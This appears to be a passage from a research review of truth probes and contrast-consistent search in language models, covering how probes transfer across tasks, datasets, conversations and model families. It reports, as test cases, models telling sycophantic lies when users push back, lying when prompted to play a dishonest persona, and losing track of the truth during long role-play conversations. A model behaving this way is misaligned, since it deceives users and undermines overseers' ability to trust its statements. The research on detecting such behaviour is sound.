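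The evidence for exactly two dimensions comes from a principal component analysis of the average activations for true and false statements. With affirmative statements alone, one component explained about 60 percent of the variance. With negated statements included, two components explained more than 60 percent, and they closely matched *t*<sub>G</sub> and *t*<sub>P</sub>. Adding statements with "and" or "or" produced no sizeable third component. The same structure appeared in Gemma 7B, Llama 2 13B and the version of Llama 3 8B without chat training.

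Two dimensions capture the main variation well, but not all of the variation. After Bürger and colleagues removed both directions, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, though it did not work on other topics. They inferred that some other features correlate with truth only within a topic. A probe trained on one topic can pick up these features, which is a reason to train on several topics in equal amounts.

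### Later evidence on the two directions

Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly supports the distinction but shows that its form depends on the layer. *t*<sub>G</sub> and *t*<sub>P</sub> correspond to the first two directions that Schouten and Bloem found without labels, and to the two that Poulis and colleagues used to explain why probes in early layers reversed on negated statements. Poulis and colleagues also found that *t*<sub>G</sub> gains weight in later layers, which fits the rotation that Marks and Tegmark saw across the layers of Llama 2 13B. Probes trained on the same affirmative statements can therefore reverse on negated ones at some layers but not at others.

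*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) found a simpler picture in small language models. It ran seven tests for a further coordinate that would separate true from false statements better than a single truth axis. True and false statements did not form distinct clusters in three dimensions, but they separated along the single axis with an AUROC of 0.795 on CounterFact, a collection of factual claims.

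This need not contradict the two-dimensional account, which also predicts a single axis when all the statements are affirmative. The second direction appears only in data with both affirmative and negated statements.

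## How far the results carry to other tasks, longer conversations and other model families

A truth probe is most useful on questions that nobody has labeled. Those questions may be harder than the training questions, have a different format or come at the end of a long conversation. To probe a different model, the experimenter fits a new probe and hopes that the same method works.

### Harder questions about the same facts

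Poulis and colleagues made statements about the same facts harder to judge. The simplest statements placed one city in one country. Others negated such a statement, joined two with "and", or gave the number of cities in a list that are in a given country. A separate set contained arithmetic with one, two or three operations, such as (37 + 15)/(12 − 8) = 13. They tested Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B.

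At layer 25 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on the simplest statements also worked on the negated and joined ones, although the same kind of probe ranked negated statements backward in layers 4 to 10. The layer 25 probe also worked on lists of two cities, probably because the model can check two cities one by one without counting, but it did much worse on lists of five.

A probe trained on lists of two had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the longer lists, but along a different direction from the one the first probe learned.

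The probes failed differently on arithmetic. Those trained on problems with two operations scored below 0.65 on problems with three. With one of the prompts, even a probe trained on three operations scored only 0.59, so the activations contained little that a linear probe could use.

Probes transferred better to a new subject than to tasks with extra steps. A probe trained on one-operation arithmetic averaged 0.96 on the three kinds of statement about cities that needed no counting. When the prompt asked the model to judge correctness, the average rose to about 1.0.

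Poulis and colleagues didn't compare the probes with the models' own answers. A model of this size may be unable to count the cities while reading, so there may be no judgment for a probe to find. The harder statements were also longer, which could have lowered the scores.

### From one dataset to another

Probes often fail to carry over between ordinary benchmarks, which differ in many ways at once. In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) tested linear probes, random forests and probes on features from sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. Every method performed close to chance on data unlike the training data.

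Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, found the same with 11 autoregressive models of 124 million to 14 billion parameters. Labeled probes trained on TruthfulQA had AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on new TruthfulQA questions. They then tried probes trained only on TruthfulQA on three other datasets: science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims (FEVER). They also trained on several datasets together and tested on one left out. The table shows seven of the eight models in this test:

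| Model | TruthfulQA to TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA to the other three | Several datasets to a new one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.732 | 0.500 | 0.503 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.751 | 0.509 | 0.561 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.924 | 0.621 | 0.729 |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.877 | 0.532 | 0.848 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.970 | 0.648 | 0.799 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.930 | 0.394 | 0.806 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.901 | 0.660 | 0.905 |

Joint training recovered much of the loss in the newer models and almost none of it in GPT-2. Every model below 1 billion parameters was a base model, and every larger one had instruction training, so the experiment can't separate the effect of size from that of instruction training.

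Cho and colleagues also ran CCS on four models, but only within TruthfulQA. CCS had an AUROC of 0.54 on GPT-2 and 0.61 on GPT-2 Medium, compared with 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.80 on Qwen2 7B. The labeled probes scored between 0.80 and 0.94 on the same models. As with GPT-J, CCS did poorly on older models trained only to predict text. On the newer models, it came much closer to the labeled probes.

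On many tasks, however, a probe may add little over asking the model directly. On the three datasets other than TruthfulQA, asking Qwen2 7B whether an answer was true gave AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.95, about as good as probing its activations. Probing did much better only on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to elicit misconceptions.

### Transfer without joint training

A probe can also carry over after training on one dataset, if the labels prevent it from learning shortcuts. Bhandari and colleagues trained the balanced probes described earlier, which read a "True" or "False" added after each answer, on TriviaQA alone. They tested them on HaluEval, a benchmark of right and hallucinated answers, and PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. These are the AUROCs:

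| Model | Test set | Small neural network | Logistic regression | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | HaluEval | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Gemma 2 2B | PopQA | 0.65 | not significant | not significant |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HaluEval | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | PopQA | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | HaluEval | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | PopQA | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.67 |

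These scores are well above chance in most cases but too low to rely on for a single answer. The neural network usually did better than the linear probes, so part of what carried over did not lie along one direction. Qwen on PopQA is the exception. On PopQA, the models often asked for clarification, which the automatic grading counted as a wrong answer, so those results are harder to interpret.

When the probe on Gemma was restricted to the 16 directions along which the training activations varied most, it kept three quarters of its above-chance AUROC on HaluEval, but its score on PopQA was no longer significant. Cho and colleagues, by contrast, found that two to eight dimensions worked best for every model. The numbers aren't comparable, because they used labels to choose their dimensions and tested on the dataset they had trained on. Still, a small set of directions that is enough for familiar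 questions may leave out what a probe needs for obscure ones.

The probes also depended on the token they were trained on. Without the added "True" or "False", Gemma's probe still worked at the end of the answer, but Llama's was near chance and no probe for Qwen had a significant score.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

Results from larger models are more encouraging, with some clear exceptions. For tests on Llama 3.3 70B, Ying and colleagues wrote true and false statements of five kinds: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds, and ethics. Probes trained on any one kind had AUROCs above 0.95 on new statements of that kind and worked well on the other four.

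The same probes had AUROCs of about 0.55 on two kinds of lie. In the first, the model answered a science or math question, then got the question again from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a different answer. Ying and colleagues counted a switch to the user's answer as a sycophantic lie. In the second, they prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and counted true statements as lies because they broke that instruction.

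A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on every one, including both kinds of lie. A single direction therefore worked for all of them, although training on any one kind of data had not found it. This direction must reflect what the prompt asked for as well as literal truth, because the labels for the pretend-dishonest prompts were the opposite of literal truth.

Joint training helps with the kinds of falsehood included in the training data. Ying and colleagues warned that a broadly trained probe may still miss new kinds of deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes on role-played characters and likewise identified the mix of training data as the biggest difference between the probes.

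A general direction can detect truth without improving the model's answers when used to change them. Ying and colleagues adjusted the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along various directions and measured how strongly the model favored right answers over wrong ones. Adjusting along directions specific to one kind of truth usually strengthened this preference slightly, while adjusting along the general direction weakened it.

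### What a score below chance means

An AUROC of 0.2 means that a false answer scores higher than a true one in 80 percent of comparisons, so reversing the probe would raise its AUROC to 0.8. A score well below chance is therefore evidence that the activations contain usable information. But the relation between that information and the truth differs from the one the probe learned in training, and the experimenter needs labels or some other clue to discover this.

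Cho and colleagues found that probes trained on TruthfulQA did worse than chance on HaluEval, with AUROCs of 0.18 to 0.47, while a new probe trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. They inferred that the information was present but lay along a different direction. The two directions were nearly orthogonal, with an absolute cosine similarity of 0.08.

Directions at right angles might seem to give unrelated scores, which would put the AUROC near 0.5. This holds only if the activations vary equally in every direction. Ying and colleagues therefore compared two probes *a* and *b* with a version of the cosine that takes the covariance Σ of the test activations into account:

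cos<sub>Σ</sub>(*a*, *b*) = *a*<sup>T</sup>Σ*b* / √(*a*<sup>T</sup>Σ*a* · *b*<sup>T</sup>Σ*b*)

Suppose two probes have directions *a* = (1, 1) and *b* = (1, −1), which are at right angles. If the first coordinate has a variance of 9, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated, the covariance-weighted cosine is (9 − 1)/10 = 0.8, and the probes rank most statements alike. If the variances are swapped, the cosine is −0.8, and the probes rank most statements in opposite order. In tests by Ying and colleagues, the weighted cosine explained 98 percent of the variation in how well probes carried over, compared with 56 percent for the ordinary cosine.

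The format of HaluEval probably matters too. Cho and colleagues included the passages that accompany its questions, while Bhandari and colleagues removed them and tested the models' own answers. Their probes, trained on TriviaQA, had AUROCs of about 0.7 instead of a reversed score. When a passage is present, a probe trained on HaluEval might succeed by detecting whether the answer matches the passage, a different task from judging a misconception.

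A reversed score doesn't even require a representation of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained classifiers on only the wording of the statements used by Marks and Tegmark, then compared their accuracy with the published difference-in-means probes on Llama 2:

| Training statements | Test statements | Wording only | 13B probe | 70B probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
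| Cities and their negations | Negated Spanish translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "larger than" | "smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |

In the first two rows, wording didn't help predict whether statements were true, yet the probes were nearly perfect, which is good evidence that something more than wording carried over. In the last row, the 13B probe was wrong almost as often as the classifier that saw only the words. A classifier could learn that a statement is true when the larger number comes first, and "smaller than" reverses that rule. The 13B probe may have learned something similar, so its accuracy of 0.07 doesn't show that the model represents the truth of "smaller than" statements backward.

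### When a conversation reverses the probe

The relation between a probe's score and the truth can also change within one conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They trained a logistic regression on the activations at "Yes" or "No" in answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

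The researchers began with a short prompt that announced "opposite day" and gave examples of reversed answers. After a few turns, the probe scored false answers above true ones. The probe may have learned only which answer the model was supposed to give. The researchers therefore added opposite-day prompts to the training data, with labels based on the truth, so that the probe had to work whether or not the prompt called for reversed answers.

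They then replayed two longer conversations as if Gemma had taken part in them. In one, the model discussed whether it was conscious. In the other, it described the spiritual power of chakras and eventually called itself a god. To calculate the probe's margin, the researchers subtracted the wrong answer's score from the right answer's score for each question, then added up the differences. If the right answer scores 2 and the wrong one −2, that question contributes 4. If the scores later become −1 and 1, it contributes −2, because the probe now scores the wrong answer higher.

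For general questions, the margin stayed positive throughout both conversations. For questions about the topic of the conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?", it became negative. (Qualia are subjective experiences.) The model's own answers changed in much the same way, as these accuracies in percent show:

| Questions | No conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
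|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 36.4 | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not tested | 0 |

The probe thus failed on the same questions as the output. Reading an earlier layer would not have helped, because the reversal appeared as soon as a probe could separate true from false answers at all, about a third of the way through the network, and continued through the later layers. But in the quirky models of Mallen and colleagues, probes in the middle layers mostly still tracked the truth when the output was wrong.

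Lampinen and colleagues favored role-play as the explanation over a lasting change in what the model knows. When a script had two copies of a model argue about whether they were conscious, the margin switched back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Asking the model to critique its earlier replies about chakras moved the margin partway back. Science-fiction stories about similar subjects changed the margin much less, perhaps because the model was clearly telling a story and not speaking for itself.

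On this reading, the probe tracks what is true according to the character who is speaking. A question that begins "Do you" may be about that character, as a question about what Bob thinks is about Bob. The chakras conversation was meant to include less ambiguous questions, and the margin reversed there too.

The effect was weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Larger models may adapt more to the role they play, but the smallest model may also have been worse at using a long conversation. Qwen3 14B showed the same reversal on opposite day. But it answered only 52 percent of the consciousness questions correctly before any conversation, so the researchers could not test it further.

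### CCS after a long conversation

Lampinen and colleagues repeated these tests with CCS at the middle layer of Gemma 3 27B. They ran CCS 100 times and kept the 70 runs whose probes were at least 90 percent accurate on new general questions without a conversation. Without a conversation, these probes usually also scored above chance on questions about consciousness and chakras, but after the conversations they often scored at or below chance on both.

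CCS was less robust than logistic regression on general questions. After a long conversation, the probes' accuracy often fell below chance, even on basic facts unrelated to the conversation.

This failure was visible because Lampinen and colleagues fixed the probe's sign before the conversation began, by keeping only runs that already gave the right answers to general questions. Accuracy could then fall below 50 percent, as it could for someone using the probe without labels. Under the rule that Burns and colleagues used, an accuracy of 20 percent would have counted as 80 percent.

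Because of the sign ambiguity, the CCS loss does not reveal such a reversal. Reversing the whole probe would not fix the problem if the probe still works on some questions in the same conversation, as happens with logistic regression. The experimenter would have to know which questions the conversation had affected.

These results come from a small number of conversations, because each needed its own set of questions. They show that a long conversation can reverse a probe's output, but they don't measure how often this happens in ordinary use.

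### Encoders and decoders with the same loss

Sadiekh and colleagues ran the broadest test of CCS across model families in their comparison of harmful and safe statements. Their models ranged from 110 million to 9 billion parameters. The smaller ones included versions of DeBERTa (encoder-only), GPT-2 and GPT-Neo (both autoregressive), and an encoder-decoder built from BERT.

Their extension, called Polarity-Aware CCS, checks whether a probe treats a statement and its opposite consistently. One pair was "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". Adding "Yes" or "No" to each gives four texts and four probe outputs. If *s* stands for the safe statement and *u* for the harmful one, the two measures are:

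- polar consistency = ½[(*p*(*s*, yes) − *p*(*u*, no))² + (*p*(*s*, no) − *p*(*u*, yes))²], with a minus sign if the probe favors the safe side with one answer word and the harmful side with the other
- contradiction index = *p*(*s*, yes) · *p*(*u*, yes) + *p*(*s*, no) · *p*(*u*, no)

Accepting a statement should go with rejecting its opposite, so a consistent probe has values near zero for the first measure and low values for the second. Sadiekh and colleagues gave these invented examples:

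| Case | *s*, yes | *s*, no | *u*, yes | *u*, no | Polar consistency | Contradiction index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts the safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| Accepts the harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Accepts both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

The first two rows have almost the same values, although the probe accepts opposite statements in the two cases. The measures can detect contradictions, but they have the same sign ambiguity as CCS.

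As a control, the researchers replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed polar consistency by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322. Switching between pairs with and without direct negation changed these measures by only 0.030 and 0.073. The probes in these models were therefore responding to the meaning of "not", not just to the sentence's form.

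The "ttt" texts are another reason not to read much into the similar median accuracies of encoder and decoder layers. A third of the results in that comparison came from these texts, which a probe should not be able to separate, so they pull both medians toward chance.

Sadiekh and colleagues suggested that results varied less from layer to layer in encoders than in decoders because encoders can attend to the whole text. But the models also differed in training data and size, and the researchers read the first token in encoders and the last token in decoders, so the attention mask is only one possible cause.

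### Recurrent language models

Recurrent language models help separate the effects of autoregressive training from those of the transformer architecture. Mamba, for example, predicts the next token, as GPT-J does, but has no attention. It reads from left to right and updates a fixed-size memory, keeping or discarding information depending on the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, notes that researchers developed and tested most of the methods it covers on autoregressive transformers, and that many don't directly apply to recurrent models.

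Probes do apply. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the quirky-model experiment on Mamba 2.8B and on BTLM 3B, a transformer of similar size trained on the same collection of text. They fine-tuned a copy of each model for each of 11 tasks, trained probes on Alice's easy questions and tested them on Bob's hard ones. The average AUROCs were:

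| Probe | Mamba 2.8B (recurrent) | BTLM 3B (transformer) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression on contrast pairs | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| CCS | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CRC | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| CCS trained on all questions | 0.54 | 0.54 |

(The paper's summary gives 0.52 for logistic regression on contrast pairs in BTLM, but its results for the separate tasks average 0.71.)

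CCS did equally well on Mamba and BTLM, and its average is close to the 0.71 that Mallen and colleagues found across eight other autoregressive transformers. Training on all the questions, including Bob's, lowered its performance equally in both models. CCS can therefore work without attention, but removing attention doesn't fix its weaknesses.

The averages are equal, but scores on individual tasks differ widely, so a result for one task on one model is weak evidence about the same task on another. On science questions, CCS reached 0.93 on Mamba and 0.61 on BTLM, while on multiplication it reached 0.63 on Mamba and 0.82 on BTLM. On the hemisphere questions in Mamba, CCS was near chance at 0.48, although logistic regression on the same contrast pairs reached 0.87.

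Mamba and BTLM both predict the next token and read only earlier text. Their similar results can't show which of these shared features matters for CCS, or whether an encoder would have done better.

Azaria and Mitchell's argument that representing truth helps a model predict the next token applies to either architecture. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) developed a version of this argument in controlled experiments, based on the idea that true statements tend to appear alongside other true ones, and false statements alongside false ones. It found that models given enough training also acquire a truth direction that doesn't depend on particular words, but this direction emerges more slowly.

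### Matched encoders and decoders

A direct test of architecture needs an encoder and an autoregressive model of the same size, trained on the same data. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) released such models in the Ettin suite, which has five pairs ranging from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. Each pair contains an encoder-only model and a decoder-only model trained with the same recipe on the same data, using up to 2 trillion tokens.

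Running the same truth probe on both models in each pair would remove most of the differences that complicate the comparison between DeBERTa and GPT-J. No such study was found. It might be less informative because the models are small, and CCS has done poorly on most small models of either kind.

### Base models and their descendants

Developers often make several models from one base model by training it further, and some of what a probe needs seems to survive that training. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each layer. They trained a probe on each head's output to tell truthful answers from hallucinated ones, given a text or image that contained the evidence. They called the probe's accuracy the head's "Truth Score".

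They then compared the scores of a base model's heads with those of the same heads in its descendants. Vicuna 7B and Qwen2.5 7B both have descendants that also process images. Within each lineage, the correlations were about 0.77 to 0.98. When they used different datasets for the base model and the descendant, Vicuna's correlations with its descendants were still 0.51 to 0.64, while those with the unrelated Mistral 7B were only 0.04 to 0.08.

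Models within a lineage are probably similar because further training changes their weights very little. Attention weights differed on average by about 0.03 between Vicuna and its descendants, and by about 1.01 between Vicuna and Mistral.

The near-zero correlation with Mistral is weaker evidence than it looks, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Two model families could have equally informative heads in different positions, and their scores would still be uncorrelated.

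Choi and colleagues also strengthened the high-scoring heads, which made the models follow the evidence better. Scores from the base model worked about as well in its descendants as the descendants' own scores. This suggests that someone who knows where to probe a base model can start from the same place in its descendants. But the scores measure the use of evidence in the prompt rather than knowledge from training, and a similar score doesn't mean that the same probe weights would work.

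Further training can also change how different kinds of truth relate to one another. Ying and colleagues trained probes on definitions, facts, logic and fiction, then tested them on sycophantic lies. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of Llama 70B and 8B, but 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Chat training had moved sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods, so a test on the base model would have overestimated how well a probe detects them in the chat model.

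Across model families, the general pattern is more stable than the weights of any particular probe. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* examined 14 small models from six families. At the depth where truth was easiest to read, attention contributed more to the truth direction than the feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each position separately. One layer later, the feed-forward parts worked against it. Cho and colleagues found that correctness took up few dimensions in all five of their model families. But when they transferred a trained probe between GPT-2 and Qwen2 7B, in either direction, using a simple projection to match the lengths of the activations, its AUROC was only 0.44 to 0.48.

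### Larger models and reasoning models

The largest models in these studies have 70 billion parameters, and we found no study of truth probes on larger models. This matters because two of the problems described above, following a character's opinion and reversing over a conversation, seemed to get worse with model size.

Reasoning models raise a further difficulty because they write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering. Such a model may not judge a statement when it first reads it, and may change its judgment several times before it answers. Poulis and colleagues did not test reasoning models, but they cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues that probed them to check whether the models' answers were right. No study was found that applied CCS to reasoning models.
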